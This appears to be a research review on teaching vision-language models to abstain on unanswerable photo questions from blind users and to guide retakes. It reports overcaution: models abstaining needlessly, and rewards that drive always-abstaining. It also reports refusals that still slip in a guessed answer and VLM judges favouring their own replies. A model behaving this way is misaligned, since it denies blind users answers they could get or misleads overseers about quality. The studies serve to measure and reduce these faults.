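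A developer can reduce needless abstentions after training by lowering the score of the token that begins a refusal. In one Qwen run, this reduced needless abstentions from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised unsupported answers from 6.0% to 10.3%.

An untrained model with a filter can abstain about as well. With a filter based on SigLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, the original Qwen model had the same 6.0% rate of unsupported answers, with 25.8% needless abstentions. The trained model's main advantage was that it answered more questions correctly when it had the right image (45.4% against 38.4%). For text-only language models, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes a broader case for training only for accuracy and then filtering the answers. This approach was competitive with abstention training, and the developer could still adjust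 the share of questions answered afterwards.

### Refusals that also contain an answer

A model can learn the wording of a refusal without learning to withhold the answer. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues compared four kinds of training on three open models in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026). They used 10,000 training examples and tested the models on 900 unanswerable questions from MoHoBench, a benchmark that measures whether models admit that an image doesn't contain the answer to a question.

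Besides ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers tested three methods that learn from pairs of better and worse replies. DPO trains the model to favor the better reply more strongly than a copy of the original model does. ORPO combines ordinary fine-tuning with a preference for the better reply, and SimPO learns the preference without using a copy of the original model. The models received no instruction to abstain. Each cell below gives the share of questions the model refused, followed by the share of replies that mixed a refusal with an attempt to answer.

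| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% / 1.8% | 26.6% / 1.6% | 34.7% / 2.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.7% / 27.9% | 90.3% / 17.1% | 94.9% / 17.7% |
| DPO | 40.4% / 2.1% | 31.1% / 1.0% | 88.7% / 24.1% |
| ORPO | 83.9% / 33.2% | 87.3% / 13.4% | 94.2% / 22.3% |
| SimPO | 20.0% / 2.8% | 27.7% / 1.7% | 38.9% / 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO made all three models refuse most of the questions, but many of the replies also included an answer. A reply such as "I can't read the dose, but it is 200 mg" could be as dangerous as a plain guess. The effect of DPO depended heavily on the model.

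Training also changed the reasons the models gave. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave no clear reason in 10.2% of its replies and cited insufficient evidence or a similar problem with the question in 24.4%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the shares were 0% and 94.9%. These shares are based on the stated reasons, so a model that had merely learned a stock explanation would score just as well.

Suresh and colleagues found no sign that the trained models refused everything. None of the models declined to explain what was in each of 176 images, and their accuracy on MMMU, a general test of image understanding, didn't change detectably. But a request to describe an image is nothing like the questions the models had learned to refuse. A better check would be to ask them specific questions that can be answered from the same images. MoHoBench also has little to do with bad photos, since about a third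 of its test questions are subjective or philosophical.

### Choosing rewards

Fine-tuning trains the model to copy example replies, whereas reinforcement learning has the model try several replies and scores each one. GRPO, a common version, makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The scores therefore determine whether the model learns to guess, to abstain selectively or to abstain on every question.

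The three invented systems from the section on measurement show how this works. Of 100 questions, 30 are unanswerable. System A answers everything and gets 50 right. System B abstains on 24 unanswerable and 10 answerable questions, then answers the rest, getting 47 right and 19 wrong. System C always abstains. The last three columns give each system's average reward, with the highest in bold.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Right abstention | Needless abstention | A | B | C |
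|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.50** | 0.47 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.28** | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | 0 | 0 | −4.50 | −1.43 | **0** |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | **0.50** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0.50**, if B were unavailable | **0.71** | 0.30 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | **0.42** | −0.40 |

The fifth row has two scores in bold because a model that can't yet distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions can't behave like B. It can only answer everything or abstain on everything, and answering everything scores higher under this reward.

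The first row is the usual accuracy reward, under which abstaining never increases the reward. Always abstaining gets the highest reward in the third row because errors are penalized so heavily, and in the fourth because every abstention is rewarded, whether or not it is justified.

The fourth row is an instance of a reward used for language models in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026). A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns an adjustable amount *r*. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, answering is better when:

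*p* > (1 + *r*) ÷ 2

If *r* is 0.5, the model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. If *r* is 1 or more, always abstaining is optimal however good the model is. If *r* is 0, the threshold is 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. *TIAR* instead sets the reward for abstaining to 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the model's chance of being right, estimated from its own attempts. This keeps the threshold at 50%, but the model gains more by abstaining on hard questions and loses more by abstaining on easy ones.

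The share of training questions that are unanswerable also matters. With the fifth row's rewards, A scores higher than C when 30% of the questions are unanswerable. If half were unanswerable and A's accuracy on the rest stayed the same, A would average 0.36 and C 0.50. B would still score highest at 0.74, but a model that started out unable to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones could drift towards always abstaining. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) uses similar rewards for text questions but awards up to 2 points for an exact answer, which makes this drift less likely. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), on AI search agents, lowers the reward for abstaining when the model abstains more often than its estimated ability justifies.

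A reward can also encourage useful refusals. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a language model a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly identifying the missing information. If a vision model were trained the same way and asked for the dose from a photo of a medicine bottle, "I can't answer" would earn 0.3, and "The dose isn't on the side you photographed" would earn 1. This training would require someone to label what information each photo lacks.

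Rewarding abstention only helps if the model sometimes abstains. LLaVA-v1.5-13B abstained on none of VAD-R's unanswerable questions when asked to answer, so a group of eight sampled replies might well contain no abstention to reward. Fine-tuning the model on refusals first could get it to start abstaining.

### Reinforcement learning on images

In *SAVOR*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B without labels for unanswerable questions. The model gives eight replies to each question. A reply of "I am not sure" earns 0.5 if most of the eight are wrong and fewer than 40% are right, and loses 0.3 if the question counts as answerable. The total reward gives these amounts half weight, while a correct answer earns 1. Other terms reward the model for stating a confidence that matches its accuracy.

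This method requires few resources, but it treats a question as uncertain because the model gets it wrong, not because the photo lacks the answer. It would sensibly encourage the model to abstain when it keeps misreading a legible date. But it would also encourage the model to answer when it can guess the expected answer from the question's wording, whatever the photo shows.

Removing the abstention reward lowered InternVL3-8B's score from 4.85 to 4.35 out of 6 on MMHal-Bench, where "unknown" is often the right reply. It made almost no difference on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in an image. Ding and colleagues did not test the models on photos taken by blind people.

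*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) rewards each step of a reply separately. The model describes the image, judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and then responds. In one example, the model correctly describes some capsules as unlabeled but then treats them as vitamins. Separate scores can reward the description and penalize the judgment, which distinguishes this mistake from a misreading of the image in a way that a single score for the outcome can't.

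The researchers trained a small reward model on 3,000 examples, half of which had a deliberate error in either the description or the judgment, and then used it to train Qwen 3.5 2B. The trained model abstained because of ambiguity considerably more often, and it was about as accurate on clear images as when the reward covered only the outcome.

The training and test images came from different sources, but image generators made the ambiguous ones in both sets. Most of the training images are ambiguous because of what they depict, such as pills that could be supplements or illegal drugs. The results may therefore apply better to photos of unlabeled medicine than to photos of a blurred label.

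### Which training photos to use

VizWiz photos have realistic faults, but their labels are less certain. When researchers blur or crop photos themselves, they know what the fault is, but they still need to check that it removes the answer. Swapping images or questions takes the least work, because any existing dataset can supply them.

Training with swapped images transferred well to new subjects. When *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* left one of the ten fields out of training and tested on it, the average rate of unsupported answers was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% after training on all ten. On MMStar, a test from another source, training reduced the rate from 38.0% to 5.2% without lowering accuracy. It did not clearly improve results on HallusionBench, which tests models with misleading images and questions.

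The same paper provides some evidence that the training transfers to blurred images. The training data contained no deliberately blurred copies, but as the researchers blurred correct images, the share on which the model abstained rose from 22.2% to 74.8%. This could be appropriate caution or a habit of rejecting anything blurry, because the researchers did not report whether the blurred images still showed enough to answer the questions. Reddy and colleagues raise a related concern, arguing that training on images with added noise teaches a model to link confidence to damaged pixels instead of to what the image can establish.

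*Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) provides the most direct test of transfer to blind people's questions. The researchers trained two small models on generated examples and tested them on 250 VizWiz questions with several parts, at least one of them unanswerable. An example would be "What is this, and when does it expire?" with a photo that shows only the front of the package. The rate at which the models declined selectively rose from 32% to 72% for InternVL3-2B and from 39% to 73% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The researchers warn that the questions are not representative of VizWiz. The test also contains no fully answerable questions, so it doesn't measure how often the models would now decline those.

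None of these studies trained separate models on VizWiz photos, artificially damaged photos and swapped images, then compared them on the same VizWiz questions. For now, a mixture of all three seems the safest choice. It should include both answerable and unanswerable questions about VizWiz photos, so that the model doesn't learn to abstain whenever a photo is poor. Asking about both the color and the dose of the same blurry bottle would make the model use the question as well as the photo. With cropped photos, the researcher knows which part is missing and can also train the model to tell the user where to point the camera.

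## Asking the user for a better photo

When a model replies "I can't tell" to a question about a milk carton's expiration date, the user isn't misled by an invented date but still doesn't know when the milk expires. A sighted person could see from the photo that the carton was facing the wrong way, but a blind user has to guess whether the problem was the angle, the light, the distance or a thumb in the way.

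A useful retake request takes five steps. Suppose a user has photographed the front of a milk carton and asked when it expires.

1. Decide whether another photo could help. Milk cartons normally have a date on them, so it could.
2. Name the fault: "I can see the front of the carton, but there is no date on this side."
3. Say what to change, in terms that someone can follow without seeing the screen: "The date is often near the top. Tilt the top of the carton towards the phone."
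4. Keep the question in mind. The app should look for the date in the next photo without making the user ask again, and it shouldn't complain about a cut-off logo that has nothing to do with the date.
5. Check the new photo. If it shows the top of the carton but is blurry, the next request should be about holding the phone still.

### What users know about a failed photo

Most people in the survey by Garg and colleagues found taking a good photo the hardest part of getting a product described. Only 20 of the 86 usually managed with one photo, and 9 needed more than four. Nearly half said it took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted, and about a fifth said five to nine minutes.

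Only six people were very or extremely confident they knew why a photo had failed, even when the tool had told them the photo wasn't good enough. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 4, how much each problem affected the descriptions they got and how well their tools helped them notice it.

| Problem | Effect on the description | Help in noticing it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 3.54 | 2.75 |
| Blur | 3.50 | 2.74 |
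| Distance | 3.45 | 2.22 |
| Hand position | 3.35 | 2.12 |
| Lighting | 3.15 | 2.35 |
| Rotation | 3.13 | 2.58 |

The gap between the two ratings is widest for distance and hand position. The ratings are impressions from people who mostly couldn't inspect the photos, so they may be wrong about some causes. For example, fifteen people weren't sure how much rotation mattered, but it hurt results considerably in the same paper's product-photo test.

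Seeing AI beeps to help users move an object or its barcode into view. Of the 41 people who gave an opinion of the beeps, 14 were positive and 27 were mixed or negative. Some found it hard to turn an object until the barcode faced the camera, and one called the process "a game of hot and cold". The beeps also didn't depend on the user's question, and others complained that the app tried to get the whole object in view when they needed only a small part of it.

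Be My AI offers advice only after the user has taken a photo. It may suggest a new photo, a call to a volunteer or a follow-up question about the focus. Of the 47 people who commented on this advice, 26 were positive and 21 were mixed or negative. One respondent was glad to hear that a photo was unclear but couldn't work out whether the problem was the light, the placement or the angle. Another wrote, "you have to tell someone how to fix it", and pointed out that many users have been blind since birth and have no feel for how photos work. Advice such as "avoid backlighting" would probably mean little to them, but they could follow "turn around so that the window is behind you".

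### Ten days with Be My AI

*Say It My Way* followed 11 blind people who used Be My AI in daily life for ten days. When a photo didn't show the needed information, or showed it too poorly to read, sending more photos solved the problem in 66% of cases. Retakes are often worth the trouble, but some of the failures were very frustrating. One participant asked the app how to get a better picture of a bottle and tried many angles and distances, but never got a clear one. Another wanted the directions for using a razor and gave up after three photos of the box missed the instructions.

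Better requests might have helped her with the razor. A box has only six sides, so an app that said "this is the front, now turn the box over" would have let her check them in order. After each photo, the app could also have kept track of the sides she had shown.

Participants wanted the app to offer help with the camera without being asked. They also wanted directions relative to their own position rather than the edges of the picture. If the app says "The label is cut off at the left edge of the image", the user still has to work out how to move the phone. "Move the phone a few inches to your left" is easier to follow, but it requires the model to estimate a distance, which Be My AI tended not to do in this study.

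The app also made users send a photo before they could type a question, which six of the eleven participants considered a critical limitation. Users had to listen to a general description first, and any advice about the first photo could only be general because the app didn't yet know what they wanted to find out.

### Choosing a direction

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Right this way*, tested whether VLMs could tell a user which way to move the camera, a task they call Directional Guidance. Their test has 821 photos with questions, in three groups:

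- 291 unanswerable questions that might become answerable if the user moved the camera
- 230 unanswerable questions that new framing probably wouldn't help with
- 300 answerable questions

The two unanswerable groups come from about 1,400 VizWiz questions. Twenty-six people chose the most promising change for each photo, and four others reviewed their choices. The researchers dropped questions people disagreed on, as well as photos that needed zooming, rotation or a different exposure. That left 521 questions, so the test covers the clearer cases.

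For each photo and question, the model chooses one of six replies: leave the camera where it is, move it left, move it right, move it up, move it down, or "none of the other options". The right choice depends on the question as well as the photo, so the user doesn't always need to retake a badly framed photo.

Few photos are labeled with the direction the user should have moved, so Liu and colleagues made training examples by cropping answerable photos. They used VizWiz photos in which people had already marked the area containing the answer. In an invented example of how a crop becomes a label, a user photographs a can of soup and asks what kind it is. The correct answer is "chicken noodle".

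1. The model sees the whole photo and answers "chicken noodle". It got the answer right, so the photo is suitable for cropping.
2. The software cuts away the left 20% of the marked area. The model still answers "chicken noodle", so the label for this crop is "leave it unchanged".
3. The software starts again from the whole photo and cuts away the left 60%. The model now answers "tomato". The missing evidence is on the left, so the label is "left".

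To decide whether an answer is still right, the researchers ignored common words such as "the" and calculated:

precision = words in the reply that also appear in the correct answer ÷ all words in the reply

"Chicken noodle" scores 2/2 and "tomato" scores 0/1. The reply counts as correct if its score passes a threshold.

This method can produce bad labels. If the model answers only "noodle", it scores 1/1, and the label is "leave it unchanged" even though the user still doesn't know that the soup is chicken. The label is also "leave it unchanged" if the crop removes all the words and the model correctly guesses the flavor from the color of the can. Training on such examples could teach a model to guess instead of asking for another photo.

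For "none of the other options", the researchers paired questions with unrelated photos, such as a question about a laptop's color with a photo that doesn't show the laptop. The test treats a user who missed the laptop the same as one whose question no photo could answer, though the first should move the phone and try again and the second should stop taking photos.

| Model | Correct on all 821 | Correct on the 291 that need a direction |
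|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 59% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, trained on crops | 63% | 43% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 10% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on crops | 58% | 44% |

The overall score is a poor measure of whether a model can give directions. A model that never gave one, but got the other 530 questions right, would score 65% and beat every model in the table. GPT-4o came fairly close to this pattern. Its two scores imply that it got about 82% of the other 530 questions right, but it did only slightly better on directions than the 17% expected from choosing at random among the six replies.

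Training made the larger LLaVA model much better at giving directions, but its accuracy on the other 530 questions fell from about 82% to about 74%. With medium-sized crops and the answer options in random order, it got 52% of the directions right and its overall score dropped to 54%.

A wrong direction can be worse than none, because a user who moves left when the label is on the right ends up further from it. Before training, the two smaller models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, chose "left" about as often for photos that needed "right" as for photos that needed "left". Training made these reversals much less common.

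These models are now old, and current ones may do far better. The test also leaves out much of what users need, such as diagonal moves, "step back", how far to move, and what to do about blur, darkness or rotation. Its correct directions are people's opinions about a photo, and nobody checked them by moving the camera and taking another one.

Even a correct instruction to move "left" can mislead. If the user holds the phone still and moves the can instead, they have to move it right. If they hold the phone sideways, the left edge of the picture may point at the ceiling. An app could use the phone's motion sensors to correct for its rotation, and should always say whether to move the phone or the object.

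### Advice that fits the user, and how to grade it

GPT-4V's retake advice in 2024 was long and often useless to a blind person. In *VIAssist*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) gave it a photo of a sign with only "n Door" visible and asked how to retake the photo. The response was a six-point list that covered position, angle, zoom, focus and lighting, and ended with an instruction to look at the screen. GPT-4V had detected that part of the sign was missing, but the list didn't include which way to move.

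Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on 300 examples, 50 for each of six situations, including an object entirely outside the photo and one that was too close or too far away. The model could then give short instructions, such as to move the camera to the left and try again. On 50 test photos, its replies were closer to human-written ones than GPT-4V's or the original LLaVA's were, as measured by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, and ROUGE, which counts shared words. Neither is a good test of directions. For example, "move the camera left" and "move the camera right" share three of their four words but tell the user to do opposite things.

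A VLM could grade the advice instead, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *VIABLE* that VLMs judge replies to blind users unreliably. Their list of twelve failures includes giving a definite answer about a blurry or ambiguous image instead of suggesting another shot. Vague advice that the user can't act on is a separate failure.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 plant one failure in each of many good replies to questions about short videos, then asked seven VLMs to find it. Each VLM could name up to two failures per reply. GPT-5.4 did best but named the planted failure only 52.6% of the time, compared with 45.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 24.6% for the best open model. These averages cover all twelve types of failure, but the missing retake request was among the three that were hardest for GPT-5.4 and Claude. Faulty examples can't explain much of the low accuracy, since two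 people who checked a sample found the intended failure in 94.8% of the replies.

GPT-5.4 also preferred its own reply to the reference reply in 94.2% of comparisons, regardless of which reply came first. Some of its replies may have been better, but a developer shouldn't rely on GPT-5.4 to grade its own retake requests. The problem would be worse in reinforcement learning, where a judge that overlooks a missing retake request would reward the model for guessing confidently.

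Software for photographers must also decide whether a shot is good enough. In *ShutterMuse*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model based on Qwen3-VL-8B to keep a photo as it is, refine it by cropping, or reject it, and tested it on 421 photos. The group sizes below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Good photos kept (55) | Photos cropped well (337) | Bad photos rejected (29) |
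|---|---|---|---|
| ShutterMuse | 74.55% | 70.03% | 82.76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.09% | 51.34% | 79.31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.82% | 41.84% | 10.34% |

GPT-5.5 rejected only 3 of the 29 bad photos, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 23. This suggests that recent models can differ widely in how often they reject bad photos, though the sample is small.

The numbers don't apply to blind users' questions, because Li and colleagues studied attractive composition, not whether a label is legible. Cropping also can't recover the half of a label that a user left out of the photo. The three-way decision is still a sensible model for an assistant, which could answer the question, ask for a small adjustment or suggest starting again.

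### Guidance while the user is aiming

When advice comes after the shot, the phone has probably moved by the time the user has listened to it, so "a little to the left" no longer starts from the same place. Several people in the survey by Garg and colleagues asked to get feedback on framing, lighting and orientation while they are still aiming.

*Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (Ryskeldiev, 2026) describes a tool that helps blind people photograph items they are selling online. It looks for the item ten times a second and announces the item's position on a three-by-three grid. Once the item is in the center, the user taps to take the photo. They can then ask GPT-4o mini about the photo, for instance whether a label is visible.

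Four blind or low-vision people compared the tool with Seeing AI and the ordinary iPad camera.

| Tool | Average distance from the center | Usability score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio framing tool | 46.49 pixels | 73.12 |
| Seeing AI | 122.99 pixels | 70.0 |
| iPad camera with screen reader | 127.49 pixels | 56.25 |

The improvement in centering is large, but four people are too few to say how well the tool would work for others. Centering also isn't always enough, because a can in the middle of the picture may have its label facing away. The user wouldn't learn this from the grid announcements, only by asking about the photo afterwards. Running the detector so often also drains the battery and heats the phone.

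Google's Guided Vision uses the user's question while they are still aiming the camera. McNeal (2026), in *Google’s Guided Vision turns Gemini Live into a real-world visual guide*, reported the announcement on September 1. The suggested uses were reading fine print and menus and finding lost household objects. A month later, Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, reported that Google was rolling it out on phones with Android 9 or newer. Users share their camera during a spoken conversation with Gemini, which can tell them to pan right, tilt down or step back. The Directional Guidance test left out instructions like "step back".

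Gemini gives audio cues when the object the user has asked about is out of view, according to InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on coverage by The Verge. Once users have found a product, they can ask for its expiration date. Google warns users not to rely on the feature for navigation or detecting obstacles, and says it doesn't replace a cane.

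Two users' experiences with earlier versions suggest what to test. In a December 2024 thread on AppleVis (2024), a forum for blind and low-vision people, one user asked Gemini's live video mode to alert them when it saw a person, then walked into view and heard nothing. In another thread, *Wo! Google Gemini live is getting close*, SeasonKing (2025) described panning quickly around a room to find an earbuds case. Gemini found it only after several exchanges, when the phone was pointing straight at it from close up. These are two anecdotes about software that Google has since changed, but live guidance will work only if the model speaks at the right moment and users know how slowly to move the phone.

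An app could combine the two kinds of guidance. Live cues would help the user get the object into view, and the app would then take a sharp still photo and check whether it answers the question. For easy questions, a still photo can be enough by itself, and it shows less of the user's home than continuous video does. That matters to some people, as respondents in the study by Garg and colleagues were already worried about companies storing their photos.

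### When to offer a human helper

Most people in the survey needed two or three photos, so an app that offered a human helper after the third failed photo would not interrupt most successful attempts. The number of photos is a crude guide, though. If the first photo missed the label and the second shows it slightly blurred, the user is making progress, but if both photos cut off the same corner of the label, repeating the advice is unlikely to help.

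Users can't always judge whether to keep trying. *Say It My Way* describes 24 long conversations, typically of ten or eleven rounds, with mixed results. Participants tended to continue when the app's replies were reassuring or seemed accurate. One person looking for ranch dressing in her refrigerator found it after ten rounds, so an app shouldn't force people to stop. But it should say "almost there" only if the latest photo shows more of what they need.

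Sometimes the app should not ask for another photo. One participant wanted to know the size of a sofa to order a cover, and Be My AI couldn't work that out from a picture. A tape measure with raised markings would have been more useful than another photo. Others wanted advice about medication, and the app correctly sent them to a professional.

When a question is about a dose or an allergy warning, the app should offer a human helper from the start. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 53.5% of people said they would mostly rely on human help when safety mattered most. But 55.8% would mostly use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, often because they would be embarrassed to discuss the matter with a person. The app should therefore ask before it connects anyone. Someone trying to read a pregnancy test may prefer to keep retaking the photo rather than show it to a person. If the user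 accepts help, the app could pass on the question and the photos so that the user doesn't have to start again.

### Testing whether users get their answer

Correct directions, similar wording and centered objects are all indirect measures. A better test would record whether users get the answer they wanted, such as when the milk expires.

Researchers could read the labels on a set of packages, then ask blind participants to look for a date, a dose or a cooking time on them using their own phones. Each participant would try several versions of an app on different packages. One version would give only the message "I can't tell", another would give specific advice after each photo, and a third would guide the camera live. Some packages should lack the requested information, to test whether the app stops asking for more photos when the answer isn't on the package.

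Researchers need to know the right answers, because users can't always tell whether they have succeeded. In *Say It My Way*, participants considered most of their conversations successful, but a few accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs that they couldn't easily check.

Invented results for two apps show why the outcomes need separate counts.

| Result of 100 tasks | App A | App B |
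|---|---|---|
| Right answer from the app | 75 | 68 |
| Right answer from a human helper | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong answer that the user believed | 20 | 4 |
| No answer | 5 | 8 |

App A gives more right answers by itself, but users of App B finish with 88 right answers instead of 75, and far fewer wrong ones. The researchers should also record how much time and how many photos each task takes, including retakes the app requested when the first photo was good enough. If App B takes ten minutes to read a cooking time, many people will choose App A.
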